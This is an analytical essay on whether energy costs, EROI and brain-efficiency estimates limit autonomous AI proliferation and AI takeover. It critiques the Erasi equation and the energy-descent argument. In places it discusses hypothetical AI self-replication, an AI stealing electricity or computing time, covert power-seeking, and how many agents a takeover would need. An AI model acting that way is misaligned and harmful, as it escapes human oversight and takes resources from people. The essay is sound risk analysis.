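# Do energy and resource costs limit autonomous AI proliferation and takeover?

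## The claim that energy limits dangerous AI, and the terms needed to test it

Some writers claim that the supply of energy limits how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) can become. AI systems run on computer chips that need continuous electricity, which takes money, fuel and equipment to produce. If a dangerous system needed more electricity than anyone could supply, or if the supply shrank before such a system arrived, energy would limit the danger even without laws or safety research.

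The discussion is mostly about two dangers, autonomous proliferation and AI takeover. Autonomous proliferation is when an AI system copies itself to new machines and keeps the copies running without human help. AI takeover is when AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against people's will. Either could happen without the other, since a system could spread to thousands of servers without gaining power over anyone, and a system that never left its developer's data centre could still, in principle, gain a great deal of power.

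The claim that energy limits dangerous AI combines three claims, and evidence for one may not support another. The existence claim is that a dangerous AI would need too much energy for anyone to build or run it. Testing it means comparing the power the system needs with the most that any developer can assemble. The spread claim is that such an AI could exist, but its copies could not find or pay for the power to multiply. Testing it means comparing the cost of running one more copy with what that copy can earn or steal, or what somebody will pay on its behalf. The control claim is that even a widespread AI could not control enough energy to take over. Testing it means comparing the energy a takeover would use, including any factories and machines involved, with the energy the AI could direct.

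The Erasi equation, an estimate of the power a superintelligent machine would draw, supports the existence claim. *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, raises the same possibility for a different reason. Data centres need energy to run, and building them depends on mining and shipping that are powered by oil, but the cheap, high-quality oil may be running out.

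Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, comes closest to the spread claim. Pueyo, an ecologist, imagines superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at virtually everything) arriving in a lightly regulated market economy, and asks which limits to growth would remain. Pueyo argues that with advanced enough technology, most other shortages become energy shortages, because an economy with enough energy can recover even the minerals it has scattered through the environment. Computing hardware relies on increasingly scarce elements, and recovering them would take an enormous amount of energy. Pueyo therefore concludes that the resource needs of future intelligent devices are unknown, "but could limit their proliferation".

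Pueyo words this claim cautiously, then gives reasons not to take much comfort from it. A limit on the number of devices need not limit their ability. Similarly, when an ecosystem reaches its environmental limits, the amount of living matter stops growing, but species that process more information often replace simpler ones. Pueyo also expects resource limits to loosen just after superintelligence arrives and to tighten again if growth then speeds up. Such limits might cap the size of an AI-run economy but come too late to prevent a takeover.

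### Stopping, slowing and moving

A high energy cost can stop an activity, or slow it so that it happens later or on a smaller scale. It can also change where the activity happens and who pays for it, as when a company that finds no spare power in one country builds in another. Only stopping the activity would give the protection claimed. A delay helps if people use the time to prepare, and a move may make things worse if the new site has weaker oversight.

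Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts, and energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours. A chip that draws 700 watts uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours in a year. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (a billion watts) uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (8.76 trillion watt-hours) in the same time. A computing job that needs 10 gigawatt-hours can run at 100 megawatts for 100 hours, about four days, or at 10 megawatts for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. Leaving overheads aside, a shortage of power slows this job but doesn't stop it. However, a system that has to respond within seconds needs its full power during those seconds.

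AI uses energy in two phases. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running the model on large amounts of data. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. The developer trains each model once. Copies include the trained parameters, so whoever runs a copy needs energy only for inference. The large amount of energy used in training is therefore relevant to the existence claim but hardly relevant to the spread claim.

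Even where energy is scarce, another input may matter more. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the pace at a given time, so that more of any other input would not help. For example, cheaper electricity would not speed up a developer that has spare power but no chips. A year later, the same developer may have spare chips but too little power, so any claim that energy limits AI needs to specify a time and place.

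### Energy return on investment

Worries about a shrinking energy supply usually rest on a ratio called energy return on investment (EROI): the energy a source delivers over its life divided by the energy spent to build, run and close it. Murphy, Hall and colleagues (2011), in *Order from Chaos*, a protocol for calculating the ratio, put gross output over the sum of the energy for construction, operation and decommissioning:

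EROI = gross energy output ÷ energy invested

Net energy is what is left for other uses after the energy spent on getting energy is subtracted:

net energy = gross energy output − energy invested

Dividing the second line by gross output gives the share left over. Energy invested divided by gross output is just the EROI turned upside down, so:

net share = 1 − 1/EROI

| EROI | Share of gross energy left over | Gross energy needed to deliver 100 net units |
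|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 105 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |
| 1 | 0% | no amount is enough |

When the ratio falls from 20 to 5, the surplus falls only from 95 to 80 percent. Below 5, the surplus drops steeply. Energy analysts call this shape the net energy cliff. *Energy Return on Investment of Major Energy Carriers* (Murphy, Raugei and colleagues, 2022) concludes that a source must clear some minimum ratio, but that it hardly matters whether it returns 20, 30 or 40 units of energy for each unit invested. The paper acknowledges considerable debate about where that minimum lies.

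A data centre consumes energy rather than supplying it, so EROI applies to the energy system that powers it. If that system's EROI fell from 20 to 5, suppliers would have to produce about 19 percent more gross energy to deliver the same amount to the data centre, according to the right-hand column of the table. That increase would matter, perhaps seriously in a society where every other user faced it too, but it would not shut the data centre down. At an EROI of 1, an energy source uses as much energy as it produces and has none left to deliver. Unlike an ordinary customer, an AI that built and ran its own power plants would have to supply the energy invested in them as well as the energy for its chips.

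### Where the boundary lies

All of this assumes an agreed figure for EROI, which analysts rarely have. The figure depends on where they measure the output (at the mine, the refinery or the customer's socket) and on how much they count as input. They might count only the fuel that a drilling rig burns, or also the energy used to make the rig's steel, and perhaps even the energy used to produce what the steelworkers buy with their wages.

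Murphy and colleagues show the effect in their 2022 review with imaginary sources that each yield 100 units of energy. One takes 1 unit to extract and another takes 4, so their EROIs at extraction are 100 and 25. Processing and delivery take another 9 units for each source, which lowers the EROIs to 10 and 7.7 and shrinks the first source's advantage from fourfold to about 1.3-fold. Real fuels behave similarly. The review cites shale gas from Pennsylvania, which has an EROI of 40 at extraction and 10 once it reaches the grid as electricity.

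The widest boundary includes the whole system, with its infrastructure, labour and supporting services. *What Do EROIs Measure?* (Norway and Cavalié, 2026) calls this societal EROI and notes that it is substantially lower than the EROI of delivered energy. Charles Hall, the ecologist who co-wrote the 2011 protocol, told Scientific American that an EROI of 1.1 is only enough to pump oil out of the ground, and 1.2 is only enough to refine it as well. Driving a truck, he said, takes an EROI of at least 3 at the wellhead.

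The right boundary for measuring EROI depends on the question. Hall (2025), in *Energy return on investment (EROI)*, regards the point of capture from nature as the most proper place to apply the ratio, while the 2022 review argues for the point of use. The point of use is better for AI because chips run only on electricity. Raugei (2019), in *Net energy analysis must not compare apples and oranges*, warns against using EROI to compare energy carriers that cannot serve similar ends. That warning applies to comparing crude oil at a wellhead with electricity at a server rack.

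Even with the same boundary, EROI depends on which inputs are counted. Some tar sands producers burn part of the deposit to extract the rest. As Scientific American explains, one common ratio counts that fuel as an input, while another counts only the energy that society puts in. Norway and Cavalié favour leaving it out when the question is how much surplus society receives. From the same data on US oil and gas in 2007, the standard formula gives an EROI of about 11 and theirs gives 15 to 24. As net shares, these are 91 percent and 93 to 96 percent, a small difference. Norway and Cavalié reply that the cliff applies to societal EROI, where the ratios are lower and a factor of two could be the difference between a gentle decline and a crisis.

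Even the 2011 protocol contains this confusion. Murphy and colleagues give Canada's oil sands an EROI of about 3 and conclude that three quarters of the recoverable barrels represent net energy. By their own definition, the share is two thirds. Three quarters would be right only if the 3 units were what remained after the producers had burned a fourth unit.

An EROI also depends on the period it covers. Solar panels take nearly all their energy investment up front, so their ratio is very low for the first year alone and very high for the second year alone. A technology's EROI varies with the rest of the energy system too, so a source can look viable as long as a better one supplies the energy to build it. Fabre's *Evolution of EROIs of Electricity Until 2050* illustrates this with a toy economy and invented numbers. In it, solar panels return about 1.56 units of energy per unit invested when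 gas supplies all the electricity, but 0.86 when solar supplies it all, because the factories that make panels then run on solar power.

### Why EROI is not profit

EROI does not show whether an energy source is economical, because the ratio contains no prices. The economist John Quiggin (2021), in *Energy return*, gives an example with two technologies. One turns 1 megawatt-hour of energy and $180 of other inputs into 10 megawatt-hours. The other turns 1 megawatt-hour and $600 of other inputs into 20. The second has twice the EROI, but its 19 net megawatt-hours cost about $32 each, while the first technology's 9 cost $20 each, so the first is the better choice for anyone buying net energy.

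A source can also yield plenty of net energy and still lose money. King and Hall (2011), in *Relating Financial and Energy Return on Investment*, show this for oil at $61 a barrel. A barrel holds about 6,100 megajoules (a kilowatt-hour is 3.6), so each dollar of sales corresponds to 100 megajoules. Each dollar the oil company spends uses about 20 megajoules somewhere in the economy. With an EROI of 2, that dollar produces 40 megajoules of oil, which sell for 40 cents. The company needs an EROI of 5 to break even, although anything above 1 yields surplus energy. A higher oil price lowers the EROI needed, but costs tend to rise too, which offsets some of the gain. By King and Hall's figures, the cost of drilling a foot of US oil well nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, while the oil price roughly doubled.

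Fuels also differ in value. A coal plant burns two to three joules of coal for each joule of electricity it sells, but it can still be profitable because customers pay more for a joule that runs a motor or a chip. The 2011 protocol recommends multiplying electricity by at least 2.6 to reflect this. Fabre doubts that any single factor is well established, since electricity's advantage is much smaller for heating a building. Hall gives EROI far more weight than most economists do, but in *Will EROI be the Primary Determinant of Our Economic Future?* (2017) he also accepts that a resource that returns no more energy than it takes can still be economic where producers use a cheap fuel to get a more expensive one.

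EROI is still useful, mainly when the energy supply limits how much new energy can be produced. Quiggin grants that it would be the right criterion if the energy available for building new power sources were fixed and money did not matter, or if a transition were so fast that construction took up a major part of all energy use.

Subsidies and externalities also sustain activities that could not cover their full costs. A subsidy is public support, in the form of money, cheap inputs or guaranteed demand, that lets a producer pay less than its full cost or earn more than the market would give. King and Hall state that without a subsidy, an energy producer must make a profit to keep going. Private investors who cover a company's losses in the hope of later gains also keep its electricity bills paid, but their money is not a subsidy in this sense. An externality is a cost of an activity that falls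 on people who are not party to it. In the 2011 protocol's example of diesel burned to drill for oil, the EROI includes the heat content of the diesel but not the harm from its emissions.

### Four questions for any case

Whether energy limits an activity is then a matter of fact, and four questions get at it:

1. How much energy does the activity need, both as power at any moment and as a total?
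2. What does that energy cost?
3. Who pays?
4. Did the cost stop the activity, or did it only slow it or move it elsewhere?

A very large energy requirement is weak evidence by itself that energy will limit AI, because people will supply a great deal of energy to anything that earns them a return. It is harder to say who would pay for an AI's energy than for a mine's or a mill's. A developer may pay because it expects a return. An AI system might earn the money itself, or it might steal electricity and computing time, in which case the victim pays and the price of power hardly affects the AI's decisions. An AI with its own mines, factories and power plants would not need to buy energy from anyone, but it would have to meet its needs from the surplus energy it produced.

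## A calculation that superintelligence would need more power than exists

The most direct argument for the existence claim is a multiplication. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate the power a superintelligence would draw and conclude that energy makes an AI takeover "highly unlikely anytime soon". Their formula is the Erasi equation, short for Energy Requirement for Artificial Superintelligence:

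E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of one human brain, taken to be 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more power a computer needs than a brain to do the same work, assumed to be 2.7 × 10¹³, or 27 trillion. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to exceed, 8 billion, and s is the factor by which it has to exceed it. The value of s is set at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

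The product is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 percent of the Sun's output. In a milder version, the machine only has to surpass one person, so G is 1 and the product falls to 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts. That is still roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States, which the paper gives as 1.2 terawatts (1.2 × 10¹² watts).

In their preprint, Stiefel and Coggan called this a "hard limit", but in the published version they softened it to a barrier for present-day chips. They don't think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and they suggest that synthetic biology, or machines that imitate living cells, might one day overcome this barrier.

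### Where the efficiency factor comes from

The estimate depends almost entirely on f, which Stiefel and Coggan derive from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons of mouse cortex took 270 kilowatts, and each second of brain activity took more than eight hours to compute, about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. Scaling the power up in proportion to the number of neurons gives 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain. Dividing that by the brain's 12 watts gives the ratio of computer power to brain power, and multiplying by 30,000 to correct for the slower speed gives f.

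The paper makes a division error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10⁸, not the published 9 × 10⁸, which would be correct for a 3-watt brain. The corrected f is about 6.8 × 10¹², a quarter of the published value, and the two results fall to 1.9 × 10²⁴ watts and 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts. The second figure is 240 terawatts, or 200 times US capacity, so the correction does not make such a machine feasible.

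The brain's own power cancels out of the equation, because it is a multiplier in E_brain and a divisor inside f. What remains is the simulation's power multiplied by how many times slower than a brain it runs, which comes to 81 terawatts for one human brain at natural speed. The answer would be the same whether the brain used 12 watts or the 20 watts that *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) gives. The equation therefore takes the power needed for a detailed simulation of a human brain and multiplies it by 3 and by 8 billion.

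The energy needed to simulate a brain depends heavily on the software and the machine. In November 2025, GeekWire reported a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, about 9 million neurons with hundreds of compartments each, that ran only 32 times slower than real time. It used all of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that draws about 30 megawatts according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). If Fugaku drew that much during the simulation, Stiefel and Coggan's method gives an f of about 9 × 10¹¹, roughly thirty times lower than their published figure. The two simulations include different amounts of biological detail, so the difference isn't a clean measure of progress, but a figure that varies this much between projects is unlikely to be a physical limit.

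The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a similar argument in 2015, claiming that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, compared with about 10 watts for the brain. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, worked backwards from Krauss's figure and found that it implied more operations per second than most estimates of the brain's capacity. Sandberg remarks that calculating energy use from an assumed number of operations can give any answer, depending on the number chosen.

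Jacob Cannell, a programmer who writes about neuroscience and machine learning, gets a very different answer in *Brain Efficiency*. He estimates that the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons) carry out about as many multiplications each second as one graphics processor (GPU) from 2021, which uses 300 watts.

| Basis of the comparison | Computer power ÷ brain power |
|---|---|
| Krauss: capacity of a human mind | 10¹² |
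| Stiefel and Coggan: detailed simulation, as published | 2.7 × 10¹³ |
| The same, with the division corrected | 6.8 × 10¹² |
| The same method applied to the Fugaku simulation | 9 × 10¹¹ |
| Cannell: equal number of multiplications | 30 |

Cannell's ratio makes the chip look too efficient, because a single GPU lacks the memory to hold a brain-sized network. By his estimate, holding one takes about 1,000 GPUs, and fetching every connection from memory 100 times a second would use 300 kilowatts. The same GPUs could run 1,000 copies at once, though he expects moving data to keep the energy per copy well above the brain's. Even if they ran only one copy at 300 kilowatts, the ratio would be 30,000, which is hundreds of millions of times smaller than the corrected f.

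### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not reproduce a brain's biology to match its performance, and that leaving out the biological detail might cut the power needed by a factor of 1,000, but they say this would only reduce the problem. With the division corrected, though, that saving brings the one-person version down to 0.24 terawatts, a fifth of US capacity. Starting from the Fugaku simulation instead gives about 32 gigawatts. Either would be an extraordinary amount for one machine, but people already generate more than that. Only the version that has to outdo all of humanity would still need more power than people generate.

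The argument therefore depends on its central premise, that a machine must do as much computation as a brain to be equally intelligent. Stiefel and Coggan support this by comparing a car with an ox, which differ but do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. Friction and distance determine that work, but nothing comparable determines how much computation a mental task takes. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. The person's brain uses vastly more activity to produce the same list, because people have to sort with machinery that evolved for other things.

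Physics offers a second check, through the Landauer limit. To erase a bit is to set it to a known value whatever it held before. Afterwards nothing in the computer records which of the two values it held, and because physics does not destroy information, the lost distinction has to pass into the surroundings as heat. The minimum cost is:

energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room or body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Most steps in ordinary computers erase bits. Adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only the sum, for instance, erases about eight.

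A 12-watt brain can therefore erase no more than about 4 × 10²¹ bits a second. Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten erasures for each floating-point operation (one addition or multiplication). At that rate, the brain could do the equivalent of at most 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Stiefel and Coggan's simulated human brain, run at natural speed, would do about 4.4 × 10²³. If the brain computes in steps that erase information, as ordinary computers do, then the simulation does about a thousand times more arithmetic than the brain could. The extra arithmetic is used to model ion channels and membranes, which a machine that only had to think would not need to do.

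In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the physicist Jared Kaplan argued that Landauer bounds help to counter the idea that doing what the brain does requires the computing power of a very detailed biophysical simulation. Stiefel and Coggan call their estimate a lower bound because the Blue Brain simulation leaves out learning, glial cells and much of the chemistry inside neurons. It may well be a lower bound on the power needed to simulate a brain, but not necessarily on the power needed to match what a brain can do.

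Even some committed sceptics treat the amount of computation needed as an open question. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The paper argues that if AGI as cheap as human labour exists by 2043, it will almost certainly be because AGI needs far less computation than a brain. One reason it gives for doubting this is that evolution has had a long time to make brains efficient, and engineers seldom match that efficiency at the first attempt.

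The performance of AI systems in 2026 is stronger evidence. They prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Forethought estimated in 2025 that all the world's AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of global electricity, or several gigawatts. Consumption has grown since, but it remains far below the 81 terawatts that the Erasi equation gives for a single human brain. For these tasks, at least, matching human performance does not require matching the brain's computation in the sense Stiefel and Coggan mean.

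They would probably not accept the evidence. Their paper sets aside success in limited domains, including written text, and reserves equal intelligence for systems that replicate the highest human abilities, with agency and adaptation. It also says that equivalent intelligence requires computation of the same complexity, and that clever code does not count. This makes the premise part of the definition, so no achievement could refute it. But a system that planned and persuaded better than people while using only a few megawatts would be dangerous whether or not it met their definition of superintelligence.

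### How many minds a takeover needs

The equation can also be applied to working AI agents instead of simulated brains. E_brain × f then becomes the power needed to run one agent that does the work of one person. Both that power and the existence of such agents are assumptions here. Ten kilowatts is a pessimistic figure, about the draw of fourteen 700-watt chips. One hundred watts assumes that many agents share each server, or that chips and software have improved. Cannell's 1,000 GPUs running 1,000 brain-sized copies would use 300 watts per copy, not counting the extra power needed to move data.

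| Power per agent (assumed) | Number of agents (G) | Margin (s) | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 8 billion | 3 | 240 TW |
| 100 W | 8 billion | 3 | 2.4 TW |
| 10 kW | 1 million | 1 | 10 GW |
| 100 W | 1 million | 1 | 0.1 GW |

The first row is more than ten times all the power humanity uses, so it is out of reach. By coincidence, the corrected Erasi equation gives the same total for outdoing a single person. The second row is twice US generating capacity, which nobody could build soon, though no law of physics forbids it. The last row is a little more than three times what Fugaku draws. The same equation can therefore give an impossible amount of power or the amount a single data centre uses, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured.

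One of those numbers is G, and there is little reason to set it at 8 billion. Stiefel and Coggan include it because people achieve more in groups than alone. They acknowledge that a group's output does not grow in proportion to its size, but they still multiply by the whole world population. Humanity has never pooled its thinking against a single opponent, and most people spend most of their mental effort on their own lives. Some dictators have taken control of large countries with only a single human brain to think with, although they had millions of followers to carry out their orders.

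An AI attempting a takeover would also need people or machines to act for it, and the Erasi equation leaves out the energy they would use. It might face organised resistance from people with capable AI systems of their own, and a million agents could then be far too few. The number needed seems to depend on strategy, surprise and the state of the defences. It could be large, but it has no obvious connection to the number of people alive.

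### The debate over the brain's efficiency

Cannell defends a more careful version of the energy argument in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk who expects an AI slightly smarter than people to improve itself very quickly and then kill everyone. Yudkowsky had argued that AI could far surpass the human brain, partly because the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell thinks the brain is within a factor of about ten of the limit for a conventional computer of its size, and that GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100 of theirs. If so, an AI that reached human level would already have used up most of the possible hardware gains, and could not quickly become far more capable on the same machines.

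His case has three steps:

1. A bit that costs only kT ln 2 is useless in practice, because random heat would flip it about half the time. Reliable switching takes nearer 1 electronvolt, about fifty times more.
2. A synapse works more like an analogue multiplier than a switch, and multiplying to 8-bit precision this way takes around 100,000 charge carriers. For the whole brain, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
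3. Signals lose energy along every nanometre of wire or nerve fibre, which adds up to another watt or so.

These minimums are not far below the 10 watts he takes the brain to use.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputes each step of Cannell's argument. A reliable bit does need a large store of energy, but the laws of physics allow a machine to recover most of it when erasing the bit. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, whereas DaemonicSigil reads Cannell as requiring about 6,000. Moving information requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit, and conceded that he should say so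 every time. His conclusion therefore depends on a forecast about engineering, not only on physics.

Open Philanthropy's interviews with physicists about the brain lend some support to both sides. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) is more favourable to Cannell. Wolpert presumes that evolution has heavily optimised the brain's energy efficiency because the brain uses so much energy. He also says that physicists regard reversible computing, which avoids Landauer's limit by never erasing bits, as unworkable.

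Even if Cannell is right about all of this, it doesn't follow that energy limits would keep people safe, and he doesn't claim that they would. In the discussion under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he agreed that energy is not an especially tight limit for early AGI. He thinks it becomes one for superintelligence, because a system able to overpower humanity would need more computing power than humanity has. By his figures, the world produces under 5 terawatts of power, enough to run at most 250 million agents at 20 kilowatts each. He named GPU supply as the binding constraint for the near term.

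The strongest reply in that discussion does not dispute Cannell's physics. Efficiency limits what a machine can do on a brain's energy budget, but a data centre can use a million times as much. One commenter noted that birds may use fewer calories per mile than jet aircraft, but jets carry more passengers and fly faster. Another argued that the output of a single power station, even at Cannell's efficiencies, could probably run something able to disempower humanity. Cannell answered in 2023 that a one-gigawatt station could power about a million GPUs, which would cost over $100 billion and were more than Nvidia, the leading maker, could then supply. He doubted that even 100,000 copies of the resulting model could disempower humanity. His objections concerned money, manufacturing capacity and the model's ability, not a shortage of electricity.

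Electricity is also cheap compared with human labour. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, an agent drawing 10 kilowatts would use $1 of electricity an hour. Cannell does expect AI to be dangerous, but through covert power-seeking or slow economic competition rather than a sudden leap.

### How much room is left in software and chips

All of these totals are based on a fixed amount of energy per unit of intelligence, but that amount has been falling. The research organisation Forethought estimates, in what it calls a rough note, how far it could fall before reaching physical limits.

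For chips, it starts from today's best, which perform about 10¹³ floating-point operations per joule, and cites an estimate that current technology could improve on this by a factor of about 200. At the Landauer limit, with ten erasures per operation, a chip could reach 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, or 3 million times today's figure. Cannell estimates that GPUs can still improve by a factor of 10 to 100, which is not far from the factor of 200. The main disagreement is over the remaining improvement, which would require a kind of chip that nobody knows how to make.

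Forethought sees far more room for improvement in software, which it estimates could make training about 10¹² times more efficient. It estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, while extrapolation from past models suggested that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If an operation is equally useful in both, people learn 100,000 times more efficiently. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might improve efficiency by a further factor of between 10,000 and 10 billion. These last figures are little more than informed guesses, and they concern training, so they don't directly imply similar gains in inference. Cannell expects much less improvement because he thinks the brain's learning methods are already reasonably efficient, though he admits that his argument about software is weaker than his argument about hardware.

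Even the more modest estimate, a 200-fold improvement in chips, would cut the power use of a 10-kilowatt agent to 50 watts. With conventional chips at the Landauer limit, a detailed simulation three times the size of a human brain would run on about 44 kilowatts instead of 240 terawatts. The saving is far more than 3 million-fold because the Blue Brain computer did much less arithmetic per joule than today's best chips. Even so, outdoing all 8 billion people by simulation would take about 350 terawatts, nearly 300 times US generating capacity. Anyone who wanted the same abilities with less power would have to get them with fewer operations, as AI developers already do.

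## The argument that falling energy returns will halt AI

The Erasi equation is about how much power AI would demand. Another argument is about supply. It holds that society will have less and less energy to use, and that AI will decline along with everything else. Its proponents call this decline the energy descent, and they reason in five steps:

1. Companies extract the richest and most accessible fuel first, so what remains is deeper, dirtier or more scattered.
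2. Extracting it takes more energy, so EROI falls.
3. More of each year's energy goes into getting energy, and less remains for other uses.
4. Nearly all goods take energy to make and move, so the economy shrinks, and large investments become harder to pay for.
5. Data centres and chip factories run short of power, parts and money, and AI development slows or stops.

The argument would fail if renewable energy could replace fossil fuels at a good energy return. Its proponents doubt that this can happen in time, because factories still use coal, oil and gas to make solar panels and wind turbines. They also argue that metal ores are getting poorer, so each tonne of metal takes more energy to extract.

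### What proponents expect for AI

*The great energy descent (short version)*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the probability of an energy descent in the coming decades above 85 percent and predicts that oil production will be falling before 2040. The post is much less definite about AI, saying that in some scenarios the consequences of the descent "could prevent its development". The author also thinks that finding more energy would raise the risk of extinction from advanced AI, because people would have longer to build it.

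In an early 2026 episode of his podcast, The Great Simplification, Nate Hagens responds to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that compared powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. Hagens objects that such a country would also have "a metabolism, a massive one", and that the essay contains almost nothing about energy, water or materials. He expects limits to come from permits, grid capacity, fuel costs and metals such as silver.

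Hagens still ranks AI almost alongside nuclear war as a risk to society, and he does not predict that these limits will keep people safe. He expects AI to stay unless the effort to build it brings on the Great Simplification, his name for society's descent to a simpler life with less energy. Neither of these two proponents goes as far as claiming that falling energy returns will halt AI before it becomes dangerous.

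### How far returns would have to fall

Society's net energy can fall because producers extract less in total or because they get a lower energy return on investment (EROI). A lower return reduces net energy only slightly until EROI falls to about 5, where the net energy cliff begins. With gross energy fixed at 100 units, a fall in EROI from 50 to 10 reduces net energy from 98 units to 90, while a fall from 5 to 2 reduces it from 80 to 50. To keep 80 net units at an EROI of 2, producers would have to raise gross output to 160 units, and the energy sector's own use would quadruple from 20 units to 80.

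Gross energy has not started to fall. According to the 2022 post, oil production might never regain its November 2018 level. But the Energy Institute's 2026 review, as quoted in the newsletter article *Crown Joule*, reports that every form of energy reached a new high for the second year running, and that fossil fuels met 60 percent of the growth. The same article supports the proponents' point that the transition is slow. Oil, gas and coal supplied 89 percent of the world's primary energy (energy as people take it from nature) in 2016 and 86 percent in 2025.

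Whether gross energy falls later depends partly on how producers respond to high prices. The post's author discussed this with Dave Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. Denkenberger expects companies to scale up any alternative already on the market, because scarcity would make it enormously profitable. The author replies that energy prices can't rise indefinitely, because once energy spending reaches about 10 percent of GDP, a recession follows and buyers drop out. This discourages investment in mines and power plants that take a decade to build, the author argues, citing the crises of the 1970s and 2008. Both crises were painful, but world energy use reached new records after each.

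### What the measurements show

Many older studies put the EROI of fossil fuels at 25 or more, measured at the mine or wellhead. In 2019, Paul Brockway and colleagues calculated the ratio for energy as it reaches customers, in the form of petrol, electricity and other final products. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed, in *The Fossil Fuel Energy Cliff and the Great Oversimplification*, quotes their finding that this ratio was around 6 and falling from 1995 to 2011, along with a warning that it could drop precipitously.

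A newer study by some of the same researchers, *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels* (Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues, 2024), finds a slower decline. It estimates that the ratio for delivered fossil energy fell from about 9.6 in 1971 to 8.5 in 2020, which reduced net energy from 89.6 to 88.2 percent of gross output. The study leaves out the energy used to build the industry's equipment, so the true ratios must be lower, but the trend shows no sudden drop.

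Aramendia and colleagues also measure useful energy, which is the heat, light or motion left after the customer's own heater, lamp or engine has converted the fuel. Much of the energy is lost in this conversion, especially in vehicles, so the ratio for fossil fuels drops to 3.5. It was 2.9 in 1971, so better machines have more than made up for poorer deposits. Electric devices waste less, so renewable electricity needs an EROI of only about 4.6 to provide as much net useful energy as the present mix of fossil fuels. Even the lowest published figures they use for wind and solar are above that. The researchers still find renewables ahead on average after allowing for storage and wasted surplus power.

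Studies of solar and wind may miss some inputs. A study that Aramendia and colleagues cite found that fuller accounting raised estimated energy use by 13 to 33 percent. The upper figure would reduce an EROI of 9 to about 6.8, which is still above the threshold.

A 2022 review by Murphy and colleagues found 113 papers with EROI values but could put only 31 of them on a common basis. The think tank Zenon Research, quoted by Ahmed, estimated that between 1990 and 2015 the EROI of wind turbines rose from 12 to 23 and that of solar panels from about 1 to about 9. The figures for nuclear power are the least certain. The encyclopaedia entry *Energy return on investment* gives a range of 20 to 81 without explaining the boundaries.

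| Energy source | EROI | Point of measurement | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fossil fuels, 1995–2011 | about 6 | delivered to customers | Brockway and colleagues |
| All fossil fuels, 2020 | 8.5 | delivered to customers | Aramendia and colleagues |
| Natural gas, 2020 | 10.7 | delivered to customers | Aramendia and colleagues |
| Natural gas, 2020 | 9.5 | useful energy | Aramendia and colleagues |
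| Coal, 2020 | 7.2 | useful energy | Aramendia and colleagues |
| Oil products, 2020 | 2.0 | useful energy | Aramendia and colleagues |
| Hydro, wind and solar | 10 or more | electricity, counted as the fuel it replaces | Murphy and colleagues |
| Wind, 2015 | 23 | electricity | Zenon Research |
| Solar, 2015 | about 9 | electricity | Zenon Research |
| Nuclear | 20 to 81 | not stated | *Energy return on investment* |

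Counting electricity as the fuel it replaces gives a higher energy return than counting it joule for joule, so the hydro, wind and solar row isn't directly comparable with the rows for delivered fossil fuels. In the same review, nuclear power ranks with wind, below hydro.

### Why the figures conflict

Much of the disagreement is about what to count as an energy input. In a video that Ahmed describes, Hagens criticised the 2022 review for including the oil that refineries burn. He compared this oil to the heat that tar sands producers get from their own deposit. The petroleum geologist Art Berman agreed and counted only a third of the refining energy, which gave oil an EROI of 18. The review's own value, calculated backwards from his numbers, is about 9.

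The two ratios describe the same oil, although they sound very different. If the industry produces 100 units and uses 11.5 in the process, including about 6 units of oil that refineries burn, society gets 88.5 units. An analyst can count those 6 units as an input or subtract them from the output, and the surplus is 88.5 either way. Berman does neither, so his ratio of 18 implies that more than 94 units are left. Ahmed is therefore right that energy burned in a refinery is not available for anything else, including a data centre.

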